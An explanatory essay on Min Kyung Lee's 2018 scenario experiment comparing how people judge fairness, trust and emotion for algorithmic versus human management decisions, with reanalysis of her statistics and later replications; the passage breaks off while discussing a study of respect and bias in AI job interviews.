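# Min Kyung Lee's 2018 experiment on how people judge algorithmic and human management decisions

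## The question Lee asked and how the experiment was built

In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee reported an online experiment in which people judged management decisions made by either a human manager or an algorithm, a computer program that decides by rules or a statistical model. Participants rated the two about equally fair and trustworthy when the decision was about assigning or scheduling work, but they rated the algorithm much lower when it selected job applicants or evaluated employees.

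Lee, then at Carnegie Mellon University, came to the subject through fieldwork. In *Working with Machines* (2015), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues studied Uber and Lyft drivers and introduced the term "algorithmic management" for the use of software to do managers' work, such as assigning, scheduling, hiring and evaluating. The companies' apps sent each ride request to one driver, who had about 15 seconds to accept it. They also raised fares where demand surged and tracked how many requests each driver accepted and how passengers rated the rides. Drivers with low acceptance rates or ratings could lose the work.

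The team interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers and read 128 posts from drivers' online forums. Drivers were mostly content with how much control they had over assignments, and they accepted inconvenient ones that made sense to them. Evaluation bothered them more. Passengers gave them lower ratings because of traffic jams and surge prices, and one driver spoke of being "at the mercy of random people". Interviews like these make it hard to tell whether people object to the algorithm or to being rated at all. Only four of the 21 drivers had also worked in taxis, chauffeured cars or similar jobs and could compare. Separating the two objections requires an experiment that holds the decision constant and changes who makes it.

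### Conflicting results on trust in algorithms

Psychologists' earlier experiments comparing trust in people with trust in algorithms had produced conflicting results. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the tendency to prefer a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. In its first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and used application data to forecast how well business students had done. Each participant chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine a cash bonus. Across five studies of this type, people who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

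In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore reported the reverse preference and gave it that name. (Lee cited a 2017 working paper by Logg.) In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, were told "163 pounds" as advice, and then guessed again. On average they moved 45 percent of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent when they thought it came from other people. Logg and colleagues also noted that later writers had overstated the 2015 result. In the control groups of those studies, participants had not seen the model err, and they chose it more often than the human.

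Lee suspected that differences between tasks explained much of the disagreement among earlier studies. Studies in which people trusted algorithms more had used tasks such as screening luggage or predicting stock prices. Dietvorst and colleagues had asked about students' success, which people may think requires a feel for character. Participants in advice experiments also have more power than employees, because they can ignore the algorithm, while an employee cannot easily ignore a schedule. Lee therefore wanted to know how people judge algorithmic decisions that someone else has to accept.

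The paper appeared in the journal *Big Data & Society*, in a special theme that grew out of "Algorithms in Culture", a conference at the University of California, Berkeley, in December 2016. Most contributors used ethnography, the close observation of people in their own settings. In the theme's editorial, *Deconstructing the algorithmic sublime*, Ames (2018) singled out Lee's experiment as a different approach to the shared question of how people make sense of what algorithms do.

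### Why the task should matter

Lee's argument starts from a distinction in cognitive psychology between knowledge that people can write down as facts and rules and tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice and cannot fully explain. A supervisor, for example, may hear that a customer is about to lose patience without being able to say how they can tell. Programmers can turn facts and rules into code, but researchers had long thought tacit knowledge very hard to program, and Lee expected ordinary people to hold a similar view.

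Lee sorted management tasks into two types: mechanical-skill tasks, which people think require processing quantitative data, and human-skill tasks, which people think require intuition, subjective judgment or social understanding. She expected the boundary between them to shift. She noted that speech recognition had already moved from the second type to the first by 2018, and thought that assessing an applicant's potential might soon follow.

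From this she drew three hypotheses.

- **H1, on fairness.** Algorithms would seem fairer than managers on human-skill tasks, and no fairer on mechanical-skill tasks. An algorithm follows the same procedure every time and has no moods or favorites, so people should think it less biased. That advantage should count for most where a manager has room to play favorites, as in hiring.
- **H2, on trust.** People would trust algorithms as much as managers on mechanical-skill tasks and less on human-skill tasks, because they would doubt that an algorithm could do the latter well.
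- **H3, on emotion.** Algorithmic decisions would evoke less emotion than human ones on every task. People react strongly to what they believe somebody intended; Lee cited an experiment in which participants reported more pain from an electric shock when they thought another person had chosen to give it. People attribute little intention to algorithms, whatever the task.

H1 and H2 together predicted that people would consider a hiring algorithm fairer than a manager but worse at hiring. Both can be true, since a lottery is fair but picks badly. But to hold both views, people must judge fairness separately from competence, and the ratings for hiring and evaluation went against H1.

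### Participants and random assignment

Lee ran the study in September 2016 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Participants had to live in the United States, be at least 18, and have completed at least 100 jobs with an approval rate of 95 percent or more. They received $1 for a survey that took 6.2 minutes on average.

Lee kept 228 of the 321 people who responded. Most of the other 93 failed attention checks. A first question, meant to catch people who answer without reading, ruled out 37, and later checks of the same kind ruled out 22. Another 10 finished in under two and a half minutes, 9 were under 18, 7 lived outside the United States, 4 took the survey more than once and 4 did not finish it. The remaining participants were 19 to 77 years old, with an average age of about 36. Forty-five percent were women, 79 percent were white, and the average education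 level was about a two-year college degree.

Lee acknowledged that this was a convenience sample. Mechanical Turk workers tended to be young and liberal, which she thought might make them more open than most people to algorithmic decision-makers. They were also somewhat familiar with the subject, since Mechanical Turk was among the platforms that Lee and colleagues had listed in 2015 as using software to allocate and evaluate work.

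The study was a scenario experiment, in which people read a short description of a situation, with one detail varied at random, and then rate it. Lee used four scenarios, each with either a manager or an algorithm making the decision, which made eight groups. She randomly assigned each of the 228 participants to one group, for an average of 28 or 29 people per group. Nobody saw both versions of a scenario, so Lee compared the average ratings of separate groups.

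### The four scenarios

Each scenario began with a general policy and went on to a specific case involving one worker or applicant.

| Task | Lee's label | General policy | Specific case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work assignment | Mechanical | In a factory, the decision-maker sends employees to check machine parts, using data on how often each part has failed | Chris has to check a particular part and does the maintenance |
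| Work scheduling | Mechanical | In a coffee shop, the decision-maker sets working hours from the predicted number of customers | Riley has to come in one afternoon with a few hours' notice |
| Hiring | Human | At a technology company, the decision-maker reads résumés and personal statements and picks the top applicants for final interviews | Alex applies for an engineering job, along with thousands of others |
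| Work evaluation | Human | In a customer service center, the decision-maker evaluates employees from the content and tone of their calls | Jayln receives an evaluation based on past recordings |

Lee modeled all four scenarios on real uses of software, including shift scheduling in cafés and the ranking of candidates on sites such as LinkedIn. She conceded that this realism gave her less control, and the scenarios differ in more than the skill they require. Riley suffers a definite inconvenience, Chris does a routine job, and participants never learn whether Alex gets an interview or how Jayln scores.

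In the evaluation scenario, for example, one group read that a manager evaluates the center's employees by analyzing what they say to customers and in what tone, and then evaluates Jayln from past recordings. The other group read the same sentences with "algorithm" in place of "manager". The identical wording makes the comparison clean but sometimes makes a scenario hard to believe, as in the human version of the hiring scenario, where a single manager reviews thousands of applicants.

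Another difference between the versions was that only the algorithm groups read a definition of algorithms before the scenario. It described them as processes or rules that a computer follows to solve problems, and said that in this case the algorithm "makes a decision autonomously without human intervention". Lee put the word "computer" in bold so that participants would not imagine a person using a computer. The experiment therefore compared a manager with software acting alone, and did not test the common arrangement in which software recommends and a manager decides. Lee also recognized that the dictionary-style definition may have suggested that algorithms are neutral.

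### What participants rated

Participants rated how fair or unfair the decision-maker's action was for the person in the scenario, from 1 ("very unfair") to 7 ("very fair"). In Jayln's case, they rated how fair it was that the manager, or the algorithm, evaluated his performance. These ratings measure perceived fairness, not whether a decision meets a formal standard. The scenario never gives Jayln's score, so participants could judge only how fair it was to evaluate him this way.

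Lee measured trust by asking participants how much they trusted the decision-maker to make good-quality decisions of the kind described, from 1 ("no trust at all") to 7 ("extreme trust"). Trust in this study therefore means confidence in the decision-maker's competence. The question did not cover whether the decision-maker cared about the worker's interests.

To measure emotion, Lee asked participants how far they agreed, again from 1 to 7, that the decision would make the person in the scenario feel happy, joyful, proud, disappointed, angry and frustrated. She reversed the scores for the three negative words and averaged all six, so a higher number meant more positive emotion. The six answers were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha was .9 out of a maximum of 1). However, the scale suits H3 poorly because it measures whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, while H3 was about how strong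 it is. Somebody who expected Jayln to feel nothing and somebody who expected him to feel both proud and angry would both score near the midpoint of 4.

After each of the three measures, participants explained their answers in their own words, and Lee sorted these explanations into themes. At the end, everyone correctly identified whether a human or an algorithm had made the decision.

All the questions were about a third person, Chris or Jayln, rather than the participants themselves. Lee chose this viewpoint because people are more willing to give an honest opinion about someone else's situation than to admit to an unattractive feeling of their own. The emotion ratings are therefore predictions of how another person would feel. Lee regarded the method as a first step that needed to be complemented by studies of people's actual experience, such as a laboratory study she and Su Baykal published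 in 2017.

### The pilot test of the task types

The design depends on dividing tasks into mechanical and human ones, so Lee first checked that division with a separate group of 21 people. Each person read the general policies of all four scenarios in random order and said who would do each job better, answering 1 for algorithms, 2 for both equally well, and 3 for human managers.

The averages were 1.4 for work assignment, 1.65 for scheduling, 2.5 for hiring and 2.9 for evaluation. Lee expected this order, but the four tasks look more like they are spread along the scale than split into two separate classes. Scheduling is closer to "equally well" than to "algorithms better", and hiring is halfway between "equally well" and "humans better".

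The paper reports standard errors, which express the uncertainty of an average, of .15 for the two mechanical-skill tasks and 1.5 for the two human-skill tasks. The second figure is impossible, because even if 21 people split as evenly as possible between the two ends of a 3-point scale, the standard error would be only about .22. The 1.5 is probably a misprint for .15, in which case the ratings still support dividing the tasks into these two groups.

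A more serious limit is that Lee asked the pilot group who would perform each task better, not which skills the task needs. Expected performance is very close to what the trust question measured in the main experiment. The pilot therefore gives reason to expect lower trust in an algorithm that hires or evaluates people, but it cannot show that beliefs about intuition and social understanding cause it.

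## What the experiment found and how much it can show

The table gives the average ratings that Lee published for each task, with the manager's first and the algorithm's second. All ratings run from 1 to 7, and a higher emotion score means a more pleasant feeling.

| Task | Fairness | Trust | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work assignment | 6.21 / 5.90 (n.s.) | 5.33 / 5.52 (n.s.) | 4.70 / 4.61 (n.s.) |
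| Work scheduling | 3.96 / 3.61 (n.s.) | 3.66 / 3.29 (n.s.) | 3.07 / 2.86 (n.s.) |
| Hiring | 5.78 / 4.20 (p < .0001) | 5.37 / 3.55 (p < .0001) | 4.55 / 3.75 (p < .05) |
| Work evaluation | 6.11 / 3.39 (p < .0001) | 5.00 / 2.48 (p < .0001) | 4.39 / 3.23 (p < .0001) |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if people in general rated the two decision-makers the same. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant when p is below .05; "n.s." marks gaps that were not significant.

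The results matched half of H1, the hypothesis on fairness. As Lee had expected, the algorithm did not seem fairer than the manager on mechanical-skill tasks. She had also expected people to find the algorithm fairer in hiring and evaluation because it has no favorites, but they rated it 1.58 points less fair for hiring and 2.72 points less fair for evaluation. The results on all four tasks matched H2, the hypothesis on trust.

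Lee rejected H3, which predicted weaker emotion toward algorithms on every task, because emotion ratings were similar for algorithms and managers on mechanical-skill tasks and more negative for the algorithm on human-skill tasks. But her scale was poorly suited to testing H3, and the scores are mixed. In hiring, the algorithm's 3.75 is closer to the neutral midpoint of 4 than the manager's 4.55, which is roughly what H3 predicts. In evaluation, the algorithm's score is farther from the midpoint than the manager's. The hiring result is also the least certain of the significant ones, with a p-value of about .03 among twelve comparisons.

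### The reasons participants gave

Participants' explanations show that the manager and the algorithm could get equal scores for different reasons. In the work assignment scenario, those who read about a manager mostly cited the manager's position. They said that handing out tasks was the manager's job, that the company had presumably chosen someone qualified, and that Chris had agreed to do the work. Those who read about the algorithm cited how it works, saying that it follows the same rules for everyone and, as one of them put it, "has no bias". They also held it to a stricter standard. Some did not fully trust it because it might have glitches or biased programming, while nobody in the manager group mentioned that a manager might make a mistake.

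Most people saw no reason for Chris to feel strongly about a routine job. A couple thought he might be proud that his manager had faith in him. In the algorithm group, some thought the algorithm would be a helpful tool that made the job less stressful, and others thought Chris might feel watched.

In the scheduling scenario, people mainly objected to the short notice, whether it came from a manager or an algorithm. Some added that an algorithm would lack information about how far Riley had to travel or how many hours he had already worked that week. About half of those who read about the manager trusted the manager anyway, reasoning that someone has to make unpopular decisions for the business.

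For hiring and evaluation, people again justified the manager's decision by citing the manager's authority and qualifications. About half of those who read about the hiring algorithm called its decision unfair. They expected it to search for keywords, lack intuition and miss qualities that can't be quantified, such as personality. In the evaluation scenario, most doubted that software could judge a tone of voice or a conversation between two people, and they worried that a few bad days would lower a good employee's score.

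Some participants objected to the algorithm for reasons unrelated to its competence. One thought Alex would feel "like a machine being chosen by a machine", and another called it disrespectful to have a program evaluate Jayln. Making the algorithm more accurate might not have resolved these objections.

The other half of the hiring group considered the algorithm's decision somewhat fair or fair, usually because the company had chosen the method or because a person would take too long to read thousands of applications. Only a couple mentioned the absence of favoritism, the advantage Lee had expected to matter most. One participant thought a carefully designed algorithm could help remove racial or gender prejudice from hiring, while another feared that it would infer ethnicity from a name and age from a graduation date. In the evaluation scenario, a small group called the algorithm fair because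 it follows rules, but all of them acknowledged its limits.

Pew Research Center's *Americans' views on use of AI in hiring*, published in April 2023, found similar beliefs among Americans. About half thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants consistently, but the largest group expected it to be worse at spotting some workers' potential. So Lee's assumption that people see algorithms as consistent was reasonable. Her participants seem to have wanted more than consistency from a fair decision, since a program that misunderstands everyone's phone calls in the same way still treats Jayln unfairly.

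These explanations only suggest what caused the ratings. Lee summarized them in words such as "most" and "a small set", without counts, and the reasons people give after making a rating may not be what led them to it. An experiment could test the explanation about competence by telling some participants that the software judges calls as accurately as an experienced supervisor.

### How large the gaps are

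Lee did not publish effect sizes, but they can be calculated from her test results. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. For fairness, it is about 1.2 for hiring and 2.4 for evaluation, and by a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is already large. If the ratings follow a bell curve and we randomly pick one person who read about the manager and one who read about the algorithm, the first would give the higher fairness rating about 80 percent of the time for hiring and 95 percent of the time for evaluation.

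Lee's main claim, that the task matters, concerns the difference between the gaps. Statisticians call this an interaction effect. A significant gap on one task and a non-significant gap on another do not establish it, because two gaps of nearly the same size can fall on either side of the .05 line. Lee wrote that she analyzed the interaction of decision-maker and task type, but she printed no result. Her averages and standard errors allow an estimate. (This estimate and the calculations that follow are not in her paper.)

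The average fairness gap between manager and algorithm is (1.58 + 2.72) / 2 = 2.15 points on the human-skill tasks and (0.31 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.33 points on the mechanical-skill tasks. The interaction effect is the difference between these two averages, about 1.8 points. Its standard error, which combines the uncertainty of all eight group averages, is about 0.36. That gives a 95 percent interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, from about 1.1 to 2.5 points. The same calculation gives about 2.1 points for trust and 0.8 for emotion, with standard errors of 0.35 and 0.30. Chance differences between the people in each group are very unlikely to explain these results, so there is strong evidence that the gap depends on the type of task in these four scenarios.

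The fairness gaps also increase in the same order as the pilot ratings, from assignment to scheduling, hiring and then evaluation. The gap is 1.1 points larger for evaluation than for hiring, with a standard error of about 0.45, although Lee put both tasks in the same category. Like the pilot ratings, the gaps fit a continuous scale better than two categories.

### Why "equally fair" is a weaker result

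Lee also concluded that people found algorithms and managers equally fair and trustworthy on mechanical-skill tasks. Her data fit that conclusion, but they also fit a sizable preference for managers. The test results imply that 61 people read the hiring scenario and 59 the evaluation scenario, which leaves about 27 in each of the four assignment and scheduling groups. With groups this small, the 95 percent interval for the manager's advantage in fairness runs from about -0.3 to 0.9 points for assignment and from about -0.6 to 1.3 for scheduling. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap, the experiment needed that gap to be roughly 0.8 points for assignment or 1.3 for scheduling.

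Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain how to show that two things are about the same. Researchers first decide how large a difference would have to be to matter, then test whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. To pass, the 90 percent interval has to lie within the chosen limits. For fairness, that interval runs from about -0.2 to 0.8 for assignment and from about -0.4 to 1.1 for scheduling. Neither task passes if half a point matters, but assignment passes if only a full point does.

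Reading a non-significant result as "no difference" is a very common mistake. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals that discussed such a result. They estimated that 76 to 85 percent of such articles interpret it as no effect, and that only 4 to 8 percent openly consider that the study may have missed a real effect.

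The mistake affects Lee's hypotheses unequally. H1 required only that the algorithm not seem fairer on mechanical-skill tasks, and the assignment data rule out an advantage for the algorithm of more than about 0.3 points. H2 predicted equal trust in the algorithm and the manager. For assignment, participants trusted the algorithm slightly more, and the interval excludes an advantage for the manager of more than about 0.3 points. For scheduling, the manager's advantage in trust could be as large as 1.2 points. Even the assignment result may be unreliable. When Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger groups in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), they again found no significant fairness gap for assignment, but participants trusted an "algorithm" less than a manager.

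### What else could explain the task difference

Lee used only two scenarios for each type of task. The interaction's standard error of 0.36 reflects variation between people, but not how much the results might change with other tasks. If the four scenarios are treated as a small sample of all management tasks, the calculation rests on four fairness gaps, and the 95 percent interval for the interaction widens to between about -0.6 and 4.3 points. The results therefore support a difference between these particular scenarios much more strongly than a general rule about mechanical and human skills.

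The two pairs of scenarios also differ in ways that have little to do with skill. In hiring and evaluation, the decision-maker judges a person, while in assignment and scheduling it uses the wear on machine parts or the number of customers. More is at stake for Alex and Jayln, who may gain or lose a job, than for Chris, who checks a component. Résumés and phone calls also consist of words, while the other two decisions use numbers. Lee herself suggested studying this last difference in future research. Any of these differences might lower the algorithm's ratings even if people had no particular beliefs about intuition. Scenarios that combine these features differently would help, such as one in which software evaluates salespeople purely by how much they sell.

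Each of the mechanical-skill scenarios has a different weakness. In the work assignment scenario, nothing bad happens to anyone, and both fairness averages are close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference. In the scheduling scenario, people thought the short notice was unfair regardless of who gave it, so even the manager's decision averaged only 3.96. Fairness ratings also varied most in that scenario, which makes a difference between manager and algorithm harder to detect.

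Lee measured fairness and trust with one question each, and answers to a single question are sensitive to its exact wording. Langer and colleagues found that replacing "algorithm" with other terms could change the answers to Lee's two questions, but did not change scores on a seven-question scale of how just people considered the procedure.

The hiring and evaluation scenarios did not state the outcome, which may matter more. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, ran six experiments with 2,794 people and found that when a decision went against someone, people judged it fairer if an AI had made it than if a human had. They traced this to the belief that AI is unemotional, and a reminder that AI can be biased weakened the effect. Their scenarios included a dispute between interns and the allocation of resources at work, so the result may not apply to hiring. Still, it suggests that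 the fairness gap might have been smaller or reversed if Lee had told participants that Alex was rejected. Lee herself cited an earlier experiment in which people found coercion by a computer more just than coercion by a human, and suggested that people might consider an unwelcome hiring decision fairer when it came from a computer.

Participants also weren't told how accurate either decision-maker was. Lee deliberately left this out, along with any details about the manager's education or the algorithm's programmers. She argued that most workplace algorithms were black boxes to the people they affected, and she wanted to isolate the effect of knowing whether a person or an algorithm had decided. This is a sensible way to measure first impressions, but people might revise them after a year of accurate evaluations.

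### Imagined decisions and real ones

Lee acknowledged that her situations were hypothetical, that she had tested only four decisions, and that she had collected all judgments at one point in time. She wanted further studies with workers under algorithmic management and with managers themselves. She defended the method by noting that psychologists often use scenarios to study opinions and by citing evidence that people behave similarly in scenarios and in real life. Her source for that evidence compared live and video-based encounters with robots, which are quite different from an annual performance review.

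Lee also cited a laboratory study she published with Baykal in 2017, in which people who had an actual task to divide up found an algorithm's division less fair than a human one. The study supports her view that negative reactions to algorithms do not occur only in imagined situations. But dividing up tasks closely resembles work assignment, where the 2018 experiment found no significant gap. Some of the discrepancy may arise because the human division in the laboratory came from a discussion among the people affected, while the human decision in the factory scenario was a manager's order.

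Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) argue in *Toward human-centered AI management* that scenario studies, including Lee's, tend to exaggerate people's dislike of AI managers. People overestimate how strongly and how long a future change will affect them. People with no experience of AI management rely on media coverage, which is mostly negative. And when a question about future feelings is too hard, people may answer an easier one, such as whether they would like to switch from a human manager now.

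These objections apply most directly to Lee's emotion ratings, which were guesses about somebody else's feelings. The fairness and trust ratings record participants' own views at the time. The objections also weaken the evidence for the size of any one gap between human and algorithmic ratings more than the evidence that the gap varied by task. Bad press and a preference for the familiar should lower an algorithm's ratings for work assignment as well as for hiring, yet the assignment ratings were nearly the same for algorithms and human managers. These biases could explain the whole pattern only if they were much stronger for some tasks than for others. That is possible, since news stories about software that rates or fires people may be more memorable than stories about maintenance rosters.

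### Lee's prediction about changing tasks

Lee thought that if software came to judge applicants and social interactions as well as people do, people might no longer care whether a human or an algorithm handled hiring and evaluation. She still expected the distinction between human and mechanical skills to predict people's reactions as long as humans remained better at something. This prediction is hard to disprove, because if people stop reacting differently to human and algorithmic hiring decisions, one can always say that hiring has become a mechanical-skill task. A proper test would have to measure what people believe software can do before asking how fair they find its decisions.

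Lee also considered less hopeful possibilities. People might continue to find it demeaning for a machine to assess them, however well it performed, or they might come to see the jobs that algorithms assess as more mechanical and respect them less. Her participants' doubts about algorithms' competence should fade as software improves, but their feeling of indignity may not.

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) provide some early evidence from Switzerland in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and another 1,488 in July and August 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and weighted both samples to represent the adult population. In both surveys, using AI to choose whom to interview based on their CVs was among the least accepted of seven uses. Across all seven, the share of answers in favor of humans deciding without any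 help from AI rose from 18 to 26 percent, even though AI had become more capable and far better known. The surveys measured acceptance rather than perceived fairness, and they don't show whether people doubted the software's competence or disliked the idea of a machine deciding.

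## Scenario experiments that repeated or extended the study

Later researchers reused Lee's scenarios and her division of tasks into mechanical and human. Langer and colleagues, who call her study well known, ran two of the scenarios again almost word for word. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured how mechanical or human each task seemed to participants. Researchers also cite Lee when trying to explain why some studies find a preference for human decisions and others a preference for algorithmic ones. Langer and colleagues, drawing on a 2021 review by Markus Langer and Richard Landers, list the skills a task requires, its stakes, its complexity and its uncertainty as possible explanations.

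### The same scenarios with different names for the system

Researchers have used the terms "algorithms", "computer programs", "robots" and "AI" with participants, often with little further description. Langer and colleagues suspected that the choice of term affected participants' answers. During the COVID-19 pandemic they recruited 722 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They kept 622 after removing those who failed an attention check or could not recall who had made the decision. About 77 percent lived in the United Kingdom and 4 percent in the United States, where all of Lee's participants lived.

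Each person read either the work assignment or the work evaluation scenario, in which the decision-maker was either a manager or a system given one of six names. There were 14 groups of 40 to 48 people, compared with fewer than 30 per group in Lee's experiment. Langer and colleagues used Lee's fairness and trust questions but did not ask about emotion. They kept the statement that the system decides without human intervention, but left out the definition of an algorithm that Lee placed before her scenarios.

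| Decision-maker | Evaluation: fairness | Evaluation: trust | Assignment: fairness | Assignment: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60† |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73† |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86† |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
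| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94† |

In the assignment columns, † marks a rating significantly below the manager's. In the evaluation columns, every system's rating is significantly below the manager's.

The evaluation result held up well. Whatever the system's name, people thought it less fair than a manager and trusted it less. For "algorithm", Lee's own word, the fairness gap was 2.06 points, somewhat smaller than her 2.72. That is an effect size of about 1.5. (This figure and the other calculations from the published averages are not in the paper.)

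For work assignment, participants rated none of the six systems significantly less fair than the manager, although all six averages were slightly lower. Taken together, the systems scored 0.23 points lower than the manager, with a 90 percent interval for the difference from about -0.1 to 0.5. This comes very close to showing that any difference is smaller than half a point. Lee's data could not show this.

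For work assignment, however, people trusted four of the six systems less than the manager, including the "algorithm". The manager's average trust rating was 5.38, almost the same as in Lee's experiment, but the algorithm's was 4.73, compared with 5.52 in hers. Lee's definition of algorithms may have reassured her participants, or the British sample may have been more skeptical. The difference could also be due to chance, since Lee's groups were small. The repetition contradicts the half of H2 that predicted equal trust on mechanical-skill tasks. Langer and colleagues point out that they would have confirmed it if they had written "computer program" instead of "algorithm".

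They analyzed the manager's advantage separately for each task, as Lee had, so they did not test whether it differed between the tasks. Based on their averages for "algorithm", the manager's advantage in fairness was an estimated 1.8 points larger for evaluation than for assignment (95 percent interval about 1.1 to 2.6), compared with 2.4 points in Lee's data. For trust, the difference was only 0.9 points (interval 0.2 to 1.6), about a third of hers. The task therefore still mattered, but much less for trust than in Lee's data.

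The repetition left out hiring and scheduling, Lee's two intermediate tasks, so even with more participants it could not have shown whether tasks fall into two classes or along a continuous scale.

### What the names and the questions changed

People rated an "algorithm" about 0.7 points fairer at evaluating employees than an "artificial intelligence". Lee wrote "algorithm" and many later researchers wrote "AI", so a lower rating in a newer study may reflect the change of word. The effect of a name also varied by task. A "sophisticated statistical model" had the highest ratings of any system for evaluating employees but the lowest for assigning work.

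In a separate study, Langer and colleagues asked 397 people about ten such names without describing any situation. On a 5-point scale of general capability, "artificial intelligence" averaged 4.01 and "algorithm" 3.74. Yet participants in the scenario experiment trusted "artificial intelligence" less than "algorithm" to evaluate Chris. The two studies had different participants and questions, but the pattern is hard to explain if distrust comes only from doubts about what the technology can do.

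The same 397 people rated systems against humans on 13 tasks, from 1 ("worse than a human") to 5 ("better than a human"). The estimated ratings for "artificial intelligence" were about 3.7 for making work schedules, 2.7 for evaluating applicants' documents and 2.1 for evaluating job interviews. Lee's pilot test would suggest this order. High stakes alone can't explain the order, since people also expected systems to do well at predicting the spread of infectious diseases.

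The gap depended heavily on the question asked. Besides Lee's single fairness question, participants answered seven questions about the procedure, such as whether it was consistent, free of bias and open to appeal. In the evaluation scenario, the manager averaged 2.70 out of 5 on these seven questions and the algorithm 2.33, an effect size of about 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the single question. The manager's score was low too, perhaps because nothing in the scenario lets Chris state his views or appeal. Lee's question was how fair it was that an algorithm evaluated him, so the answers may reflect a reaction to the idea of algorithmic evaluation.

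### The belief that algorithms miss the context

Some of Lee's participants complained that an algorithm would search for keywords and miss a person's character. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) used a similar belief to explain why people consider algorithmic decisions unfair. They proposed that people expect an algorithm to reduce a person to numbers and therefore miss how the facts about that person fit together, so people think the decision is based on incomplete information. Newman and colleagues tested this in five experiments, each with four fairness questions on a 7-point scale.

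In one scenario experiment, 199 Mechanical Turk workers read that either a company's managers or an algorithm chose which half of the workforce to promote or lay off. They rated the managers' decision as fairer, at an average of 4.92 compared with 4.21 for the algorithm's (d = 0.50). Participants guessed that the algorithm took about 7.5 factors into account, compared with 6 for the managers, and that it considered numbers such as hours worked as much as the managers did. But they expected it to neglect leadership, attitude and potential, and those who expected this tended to rate the decision as less fair.

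The largest experiment took place at a private university whose staff knew that personnel practices were about to change, but not how. Newman and colleagues emailed more than 13,000 employees, and 1,654 completed the survey. Respondents read about a new process in which either a "Human Resources Team" or a "Human Resources Algorithm" would decide on promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts. Some read that the decisions would be based on numbers such as hours worked and project completion rates, and others that they would be based on leadership skills, attitudes toward others and potential for growth.

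The algorithm averaged 3.35 for fairness and the team 3.52, an effect size of 0.11. The factors considered mattered slightly more. A process that used numbers averaged 3.30, and one that used personal qualities averaged 3.58. The algorithm's disadvantage did not change significantly with the factors, so telling people that it considered leadership did not remove their objection. Newman and colleagues concluded that people doubt an algorithm can make sense of such information, even when the algorithm has it. Employees may also not have believed the description.

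The small gap is a reason not to treat Lee's numbers as typical. These employees were considering a policy that could plausibly affect their own pay. They also disliked both versions, rating them below the midpoint of 4 on average, which left less room for the algorithm to score lower. Newman and colleagues call this a field experiment, but the university did not introduce the policy, so the employees were reacting only to a description.

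Two experiments with students examined whether more information would help. In one, 197 students read about performance reviews in which salespeople could record a video to explain their results. The description listed everything the evaluator would consider, yet the students still rated an algorithm as less fair than a manager (3.87 and 4.35, d = 0.39). In the other, 213 students prepared for what they thought would be a real video interview. An algorithm or a human professional would supposedly score their answers, and the best candidates would go on a list for future job opportunities. (The researchers ended the session before anyone recorded a video.)

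When the students knew little about the scoring, they rated the algorithm and the human about equally fair. When they also read that the evaluator would analyze the content of their answers, their facial expressions and their tone of voice, the human's fairness rating rose but the algorithm's did not, leaving a gap of d = 0.50. Lee's evaluation scenario also mentions content and tone. The large gap she found for that task may therefore depend partly on participants picturing software that listens to a conversation, and a vaguer scenario might have produced a smaller gap.

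Newman and colleagues also tested decisions that combined human and algorithmic input, which Lee had not. They told 189 people how a company set its annual bonuses. Participants found the process less fair when an algorithm mainly determined the bonuses than when a human resources team did (d = 0.47). The mainly algorithmic processes included one in which the team could adjust the algorithm's figure by up to 10 percent, and the mainly human ones included one in which the team could consult an algorithm. This suggests that people care whether a human or an algorithm mainly makes the decision, and that letting humans make small corrections may do little to reassure them.

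The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. In the experiments that measured beliefs about context, Newman and colleagues asked about those beliefs and about fairness in the same questionnaire, so participants who disliked the idea of an algorithmic manager may have answered both sets of questions negatively. All five experiments concerned decisions about people's performance, pay or jobs. They may help explain why people object to an algorithm in hiring and evaluation, but they don't show whether the objection disappears for tasks like scheduling. Newman and colleagues suggested that people might find it fair for an algorithm to make decisions about plant and equipment, but they did not test this.

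### Disrespect and bias

One of Lee's participants said it was disrespectful to have a program evaluate Jayln. In *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) compared that complaint with the more familiar worry that algorithms are biased. In four studies, American participants used 5-point scales to rate how respectful and how unbiased an evaluation was.

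Two of the studies used people's memories of real job interviews. The first compared 98 people whom an AI had evaluated in the past year with 99 people whom a human had interviewed over Zoom. The AI interviews averaged 3.91 for respect and 3.88 for lack of bias, compared with 4.61 and 4.39 for the human interviews. Both differences remained after the researchers accounted for the length of the interview, the salary and whether the person had received an offer, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

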